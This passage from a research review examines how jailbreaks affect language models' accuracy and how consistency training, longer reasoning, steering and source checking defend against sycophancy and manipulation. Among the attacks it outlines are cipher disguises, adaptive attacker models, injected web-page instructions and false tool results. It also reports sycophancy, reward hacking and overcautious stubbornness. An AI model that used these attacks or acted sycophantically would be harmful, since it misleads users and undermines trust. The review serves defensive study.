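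The earlier results from *Safetywashing* show how capability can create a link between two other traits. More capable models in that sample were both easier to jailbreak and more sycophantic. Even if resistance to jailbreaks and resistance to sycophancy had nothing else in common, they would tend to rise and fall together. Multiplying the two traits' correlations with capability gives a rough range for the strength of this link:

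0.28 × 0.67 ≈ 0.19 and 0.43 × 0.67 ≈ 0.29.

A correlation of 20% to 30% between the two would therefore not show whether refusal training protects truthfulness. To find out, researchers would need to compare models of similar capability or control for capability statistically.

Anthropic protects several of its Claude models with external classifiers, so a product can be hard to jailbreak even if the model inside it would have complied. Companies also run different tests under similar names. For example, xAI uses modified versions of MASK.

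Comparing successive models from one company avoids some of these problems. Claude Mythos 5.1 was less sycophantic than its predecessor, but also less honest on MASK and slightly worse at handling harmful requests. If one trait controlled all three behaviours, they should have improved or worsened together. This is some evidence against a strong link, though it is only one comparison and Anthropic changed many things at once.

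### Are jailbroken answers accurate?

A jailbreak can also make a model's answers less accurate, even though its purpose is to get past a refusal. Nikolić and colleagues call this loss the jailbreak tax:

jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − accuracy when jailbroken) ÷ original accuracy.

The researchers counted only replies in which the model answered, so refusals don't affect the figure. It is hard to check whether an answer to a dangerous question is right, so they trained or instructed Llama models to refuse ordinary biology and mathematics questions, then used jailbreaks to get answers.

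The loss of accuracy varied widely between jailbreaks. One method that repeatedly rewrites the prompt cut accuracy on school mathematics by up to 92%, while showing the model many examples of compliance reduced it very little. Accuracy fell by about the same amount in models with 8 billion, 70 billion and 405 billion parameters. The researchers also reworded mathematics problems to mention things like bombs, which made Claude 3.5 Haiku refuse most of them. Jailbreaks then got answers from it, but accuracy was up to 26% lower than on similar problems about harmless fantasy objects.

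Some of these errors may not be induced falsehoods, because a program that rewrites a problem can change a number or leave one out. In some versions of the attack, the researchers told the program not to alter the question, but the experiments on rewording showed that such instructions don't always preserve the meaning.

In *JailFact-Bench*, Nambiar and Pöpper disguised 99 harmful requests in five ways and got 263 answers from GPT-4. A human reviewer rated 155 of the answers (59%) "uncertain" and the rest true. All 25 answers to requests written in one simple cipher were rated true, while 63 of the 78 answers to requests drawn with text characters were rated uncertain.

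These ratings are a poor measure of how often the answers were false, because the "uncertain" category includes replies that were off-topic, incoherent or impossible to verify, and only one person reviewed the answers. The researchers also disguised harmless factual questions in the same five ways, and GPT-4 answered 469 of 495, so the disguises rarely triggered a refusal on their own. They don't report how many of those answers were true, which would have shown whether the disguises caused errors.

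*Factuality Evaluation Using Reasoning and World Modeling* (Vashistha, 2026) summarises an earlier study of more than 3,700 attack prompts, in which jailbreaks made nearly all the tested models less factually reliable. Some of those prompts asked for a false statement outright, so the study mixes side effects of jailbreaking with deliberate attacks on truthfulness. The attacks also occasionally fooled GPT-4 when it acted as the judge.

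Newer models lose much less accuracy when jailbroken. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, applied 28 jailbreaks to five sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly about biology. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its original accuracy on average, while Claude Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning effort lost 7.7%. In percentage points, the losses were 20.4 and 7.1.

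This seems to contradict the finding that larger Llama models did no better than smaller ones, but the attacks were different. Most of the 28 jailbreaks hide the question in a cipher, and stronger models are better at decoding ciphers. For each jailbreak, the averages use the best of ten ways of prompting the model. That is reasonable for estimating what a determined attacker could obtain, but it probably understates the loss with a typical prompt.

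Across all models, the loss was larger on questions that need a lot of reasoning (21.8%) than on those that mainly need recall (12.0%). Zhu and colleagues caution that five sets of questions are too few to be sure of the pattern. If it holds, a jailbreak would be unlikely to make a strong model say that honey is safe for babies.

These experiments also come close to the test for induced falsehood, because they compare answers to the same questions with and without added text. The attack that best evaded Anthropic's classifiers got 92% to 100% of harmful biology prompts past them, but reduced the protected models' accuracy by less than 5%. If jailbreaks made models less accurate in general, Opus 4.6 should have made many more errors.

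This fits the honesty view's prediction that jailbreak methods produce false answers only when an attacker adapts them to do so. Haiku 4.5's larger losses fit the capability view. However, that attack targets the classifier, and the model can ignore the added text. The result shows that an input can defeat a safety filter without making the model less truthful, but it doesn't show what happens when an input overcomes the model's own refusal training.

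## Which defences are aimed at truthfulness itself, and how well do they hold?

Consistency training, the best-tested of these defences, teaches a model to answer as though a misleading cue were absent. Han and colleagues tried it on three small models and found that it roughly halved how often the models gave a wrong answer suggested by the user. But the training also seems to make models ignore users who are right. Nobody seems to have tested whether it still reduces sycophancy when an attacker keeps looking for better cues.

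Developers can also let a model reason for longer, steer its activations towards honesty, or have it check its answers against sources. These defences have worked in some tests, but each has clear gaps.

### How consistency training works

A model that answers the honey question correctly when asked plainly can supply its own training data for harder versions of the question. The output-based method, which Irpan and colleagues call bias-augmented consistency training, has four steps:

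1. Write a plain prompt, such as a multiple-choice question about when babies can have honey.
2. Make a second prompt by adding a misleading cue, such as a user who says they prefer a wrong option.
3. Record the model's answer y to the plain prompt.
4. Train the model to give the same answer to the prompt with the cue.

The last step minimises the usual loss for imitating text:

output loss = −log P(y | prompt with cue).

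The training answers need to come from the model itself. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on answers from the much weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, its accuracy on exam questions fell from 90.3% to 66.4%. It scored 89.1% when trained on its own answers.

The activation-based method doesn't use answers at all. It trains the model to process the question in the same way with or without the cue. Let h(l, t) be the activations at layer l and token t when the prompt contains the cue, and let h₀(l, t) be the original model's activations for the same token in the plain prompt:

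activation loss = average over l and t of ‖h(l, t) − h₀(l, t)‖².

The average covers only the text after the cue, where the two prompts match. Before training anything, Irpan and colleagues tested the idea by copying activations from the plain prompt into Gemma 2 2B while it processed the prompt with the cue. The model then avoided the user's wrong answer 86% of the time, up from 49%.

Han and colleagues argue that training on a fixed set of answers leads models to memorise the surface form of the examples. In their on-policy version, the model in training writes its own reply to the prompt with the cue. A frozen copy of the original model then scores each token yₜ of that reply as if it were answering the plain prompt:

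on-policy loss = log P(yₜ | prompt with cue, earlier tokens) − log Q(yₜ | plain prompt, earlier tokens).

P is the probability from the model in training, and Q is the probability from the frozen copy. The loss is large when the cue leads the model to write something that the frozen copy would be unlikely to write without the cue. Because the replies are newly generated, training keeps correcting the mistakes the model currently makes.

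### Sycophancy and jailbreaks side by side

Irpan and colleagues trained separate copies of five models against sycophancy and against jailbreaks. The table gives the share of questions on which each model chose the user's wrong answer, and the success rate of jailbreaks on ClearHarm, a set of harmful requests.

| Model | Wrong answers: before | Output-based | Activation-based | Jailbreaks: before | Output-based | Activation-based |
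|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 51.1% | 38.3% | 36.0% | 54.4% | 2.1% | 16.9% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 29.6% | 20.0% | 17.6% | 71.3% | 3.5% | 13.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 37.9% | 26.0% | 26.7% | 88.8% | 33.7% | 72.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 32.2% | 20.5% | 19.9% | 76.4% | 11.0% | 56.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.0% | 10.8% | 13.3% | 67.8% | 2.9% | 52.2% |

The output-based method removed 62% to 96% of successful jailbreaks but only 23% to 36% of the wrong answers caused by sycophancy. The activation-based method did about as well against sycophancy in most models but much worse against jailbreaks. It usually caused fewer unnecessary refusals.

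Part of the gap comes from how it is measured. A model that refuses nearly all plain harmful requests almost always has a good answer to copy. On exam questions, the model would have given some of the "user's" wrong answers anyway, and consistency training gives it no reason to change them.

Han and colleagues report these mistakes separately from the user's influence. The figures below are averages over three models, though the set of models differs slightly for the jailbreaks. "Ordinary fine-tuning" here means the output-based method.

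| Measure | Before | Ordinary fine-tuning | On-policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the user's wrong answer | 15.4% | 11.2% | 8.1% |
| Biased reasoning rate (BRR) | 9.7 points | 5.5 points | 2.4 points |
| Fixed jailbreaks that succeeded | 35.2% | 1.4% | 0.4% |
| Requests that adaptive jailbreaks broke | 96.3% | 9.6% | 0.4% |

The BRR is how much more often the model gives the user's wrong answer because of the cue. Subtracting it from the first row gives the share of questions on which the model would have chosen that answer anyway, which is 5.7% in all three columns. On-policy training removed about three-quarters of the user's influence but did not change the model's own errors.

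The on-policy method also did less damage to other abilities. Ordinary fine-tuning against sycophancy lowered gpt-oss-20b's scores on three general benchmarks by 15 to 35 points, while on-policy training lowered them by at most about seven.

### Only the jailbreak defence faced an adaptive attacker

For the jailbreak tests, Han and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a separate attacking model against each defended model. The attacker saw the target's replies and their scores, and could refine each attempt over five rounds. It then had eight such sessions for each of 83 new harmful requests. Ordinary fine-tuning looked almost perfect against fixed jailbreaks, but the adaptive attacker got through about seven times as often. (The paper gives conflicting averages for ordinary fine-tuning, and the 9.6% above comes from its detailed results.)

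The sycophancy tests had no such attacker and used 60 fixed templates, each stating a wrong answer once. Irpan and colleagues don't report an adaptive attack on sycophancy either. The 8.1% figure therefore applies to users who mention an opinion, not to those who keep arguing. The difference could be large, since DeepSeek V4 Pro gave in more than twice as often in Tang and colleagues' tests when the simulated user adapted to its replies.

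Even moving the cue can make the training fail. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) compared four methods on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B: the output-based and activation-based methods, one that matches attention patterns, and one that rewards the model for choosing the suggested answer about as often with the cue as without it.

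All the main training runs placed the cue before the question. When the researchers moved it to the end of the prompt, the activation-based method removed less than a tenth of the influence of wrong cues on either model, and the output-based method left Llama more easily misled than before training. Training with cues in four positions fixed this problem, but halved the protection for Llama when the cue came first. All four methods also worked less well on unfamiliar kinds of cue, such as a distracting argument.

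The training seems to leave the underlying weakness in place. Gupta and colleagues had earlier identified a few attention heads that carry a cue's influence to the answer. After training, resetting those heads to the values they have without the cue corrected 60% to 91% of the remaining cue-induced errors. Resetting random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%.

### Consistency can preserve a wrong answer

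Consistency training can't correct a wrong answer that the model gives even without a user's suggestion. In one of Han and colleagues' published examples, the question is what a lighter object hue can lead to. The user suggests an answer that the dataset marks as wrong, and the original model gives the same answer without the suggestion, so the training rewards the model for agreeing with the user.

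*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) reports that consistency training reliably reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how it is scored, but made sycophantic models more sycophantic. The paper's explanation is that sycophantic replies varied much less between models than reward hacking did, so training for consistency reinforced them. The effect was strongest in base models, which have had no chat training, and almost absent in instruction-tuned ones, so the risk is mainly for developers who apply consistency training early.

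Developers can filter out bad examples before training. Irpan and colleagues kept a jailbreak example only if the model had refused the same request without the jailbreak. For factual questions, the equivalent filter requires someone to know the right answers, which makes it much less convenient to let a model train itself.

Han and colleagues also used their method to bring out facts that a model has learned but leaves out of its answers. They gave the frozen copy a safety fact, such as that children under two shouldn't eat uncut cherry tomatoes, and trained the model to reply as if it had been given the fact too. On new subjects, the on-policy version beat ordinary fine-tuning for two of three models and matched it for the third. This could help with a shopping assistant that promotes honey for its vitamins but omits the risk of botulism, although the researchers didn't test models instructed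 to omit the danger.

### Longer reasoning

A model may also resist an attack better if it reasons for longer before answering. This needs no examples of the attack, unlike Freeman and colleagues' adversarial training on arithmetic. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, tested the idea on o1-preview and o1-mini, two early OpenAI reasoning models.

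In the arithmetic and mathematics tests, the attacker controlled one section of the prompt and tried to make the model answer 42, add one to the correct answer or multiply it by seven. One attack filled the section with examples of the wrong behaviour. Another used a language model that had up to 25 tries and learned from its failures. For a given amount of attacking effort, the success rate usually fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. Sometimes it rose first, probably because a model that reasons very little can't work out how to do what the attacker wants.

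The factual test gave the model a difficult question and a web page containing the answer. The attacker had added instructions to the page telling the model to output a fixed code word. When the model did enough reasoning, the attack stopped working in most settings.

These results are only indirect evidence about inputs that make models say false things. A code word wouldn't mislead anyone, and in the arithmetic tests the prompt specified which section to ignore. The honey seller's article comes with no such instruction, so the model has to work out for itself that the article is unreliable.

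Zaremba and colleagues also found several cases where more reasoning didn't help:

- **Ambiguous rules.** Attackers could reword a harmful request until it was unclear whether answering broke any rule.
- **Shortened reasoning.** One attack got the model to think less, which worked well on o1-mini and less well on o1-preview.
- **Unproductive reasoning.** At most settings, attacks succeeded more often when the model reasoned for an unusually long time than when it reasoned for a typical time.
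- **Direct control of the input's numbers.** An attacker with access to the model's internals could optimise these numbers, and succeeded almost every time when allowed to control enough of them.

In one example of the last attack, the model reached the correct answer, 259, in its reasoning and noted that it should ignore the attacker's section, but then answered 42. Longer reasoning can't protect an answer if the attack takes effect after the reasoning ends.

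*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu and Xiang, 2025) reports that longer reasoning also made DeepSeek R1, Qwen3 and Phi's reasoning models more robust. But when attackers could access the reasoning itself, longer reasoning consistently made the models less robust. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra reasoning most helps models that are already robust, which makes it a poor replacement for other defences.

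*Room to Reconsider* (2026) argues that when a user pushes back, the length allowed for the model's reply determines whether the pushback makes it sycophantic or helps it correct itself. A bare challenge can be useful feedback if the model has room to reason. But reasoning alone isn't enough against a persistent user, as the collapses in Tang and colleagues' tests showed.

### Steering towards honesty and away from sycophancy

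Steering requires no further training of the model. Góral, Winkels and Basart (2025), in *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models*, compared activations from prompts designed to bring out honest and dishonest behaviour, and found the main direction of difference at each layer. They then added that direction while the model wrote its reply. To avoid pushing too hard at one point, they spread the push over the layers in a bell curve:

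strength at layer l = exp(−(l − μ)² / 2σ²).

Here μ is the layer where the push is strongest and σ controls how widely it spreads. On MASK, this gave the best results for six of seven open models with between 1 and 14 billion parameters. The honesty scores for four of them show how much the method matters:

| Model | No steering | Steering at one layer | Steering across layers |
|---|---|---|---|
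| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.8% | – | 38.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 18.9% | 40.7% | 32.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 27.0% | 24.4% | 33.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 23.4% | 20.9% | 30.1% |

Steering at one layer made both Qwen models less honest. The scores are low enough that evasive replies probably count against the model, so they aren't comparable with the top score of 96% on MASK's leaderboard. Even so, the steered models were far from reliably stating what they believed. Góral and colleagues also chose their settings using a quarter of MASK but report results for all of it, which may make the gains look slightly larger than they are.

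Their experiments focused on MASK, so they don't show whether this kind of steering weakens refusal, as strong steering towards truthfulness did in Mahmoud and colleagues' tests. The method also requires access to a model's activations, which a company that rents a closed model usually doesn't have.

Another problem with steering against sycophancy is that a model can become less agreeable without becoming more truthful. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) steered Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 3 32B towards critical roles such as a sceptic or a judge, using directions that other researchers had extracted without any examples of sycophancy. On average, the role directions reduced preference for the user's view 68% as much as a direction built specifically to target sycophancy on Gemma, and 98% as much on Qwen.

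The main test used philosophical opinions, which have no agreed right answers. On Gemma, the most effective role lowered the rate of agreement by only 9.6 percentage points, from 59.7%. On Qwen, steering in random directions also reduced agreement, so part of the effect there may come from disturbing the model at all. Very strong steering made Qwen repeat itself.

Kelkar and colleagues checked whether the steered Qwen model would start denying facts. It correctly judged all 16 true and false claims when steered towards the sceptic or the judge. This is reassuring, but 16 simple claims are too few to show that a model would still accept an unexpected true correction.

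### Checking answers against sources

A chatbot that looks up the health department's page before replying has a better reason to resist a parent who insists that honey is safe, but checking a source protects the answer only if the source is sound. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tested the effect of unsound sources. They took exam questions that Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two versions of GPT-5.6 (Terra and Luna) had answered correctly, then added a claim for a plausible wrong answer.

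The models adopted a wrong answer far more often when the prompt attributed it to a credible outside source than when it presented it as the user's opinion. They were especially likely to adopt a false result from a lookup tool, and most gave nearly as much weight to a user's report of what the tool had returned. When the user and a trustworthy-sounding source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually adopted the source's.

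An attacker who can't persuade a model through a user message could therefore present the same claim as a search result. To prevent this, the system would have to confirm that the search took place, and the model would have to weigh the result against what it already knows. Search also did little to help GPT-4o answer the obscurely reworded questions in *The Illusionist's Prompt*.

### Ignoring true corrections

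Shapira and colleagues' results also suggest why it is hard to make a model resist users without making it stubborn. They argue that factual sycophancy comes mostly from giving a user's claim too much weight as evidence, rather than from trying to please. When they told a model that only an independent grader would see its answer, the user's false belief still swayed it about as much.

A further test used a mixture of questions. On half, the model had been right and the prompt supported a wrong answer, and on the other half, the model had been wrong and the prompt supported the right one. Opus 5 was less willing than Sonnet 5 to change its answer for anyone, even when it should have. Opus adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Sonnet. When the suggestion came from a credible source, Opus adopted it 27% of the time and Sonnet 98%. The results for user suggestions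 alone would therefore make Opus look much better than it is.

System prompts that warned the models about sycophancy had a similar side effect. The prompts mentioned only users, but they made the models less responsive to reliable sources as well as to users. The two declines had a correlation of 0.87 across the four models.

This is probably because sycophancy and accepting valid corrections depend partly on the same weights. Shapira and colleagues set to zero the 1,000 weights, out of billions, that most supported sycophantic answers in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Sycophancy fell and general abilities stayed nearly the same, but the models also accepted fewer valid corrections from credible sources. When the researchers instead chose 1,000 weights that supported updating on such sources, about a third were the same.

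Gupta and colleagues found that consistency training has this problem too. They compared two losses of influence:

selectivity ratio = fall in influence of correct cues ÷ fall in influence of wrong cues.

A defence counted as selective if correct cues lost at most half as much influence as wrong ones, a ratio of 0.5 or less. Apart from one outlier, where the output-based method had barely reduced the influence of wrong cues on Llama, the ratio was between 1.10 and 1.36, so correct cues lost slightly more influence than wrong ones. Using the known right answers to select better training targets didn't solve this, and mostly weakened the protection against wrong cues as well.

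Training a model to resist users' corrections can make it less accurate, even if it improves the model's score on a test in which users are always wrong. Suppose a model at first answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. Users wrongly dispute 10 of its correct answers and offer the right answer to all 20 it got wrong. If the model follows them half the time, it loses 5 correct answers and gains 10, for a total of 85. If training reduces this to one time in ten, it loses 1 and gains 2, for a total of 81.

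Some methods do better because they train for cases where the user is right as well as cases where the user is wrong. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) describes a method that rewards careful reasoning instead of general scepticism. In one test, a hesitant user suggested the right answer to 1,000 questions that a model had got wrong. The trained models accepted 65% to 80% of these corrections, depending on the model, and also resisted false suggestions well. LLaMA 2 accepted 75% of true corrections when prompted to reason step by step, compared with 72% for the trained version, but the prompted model was poor at resisting false ones.

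Gupta and colleagues also point to an experiment in which the cue was right half the time and models earned a reward for correct answers either way. These models resisted wrong cues and still performed well when the cue was right. This seems a more promising way to train a model that must handle both a parent repeating a myth about honey and a paediatrician correcting a mistake.
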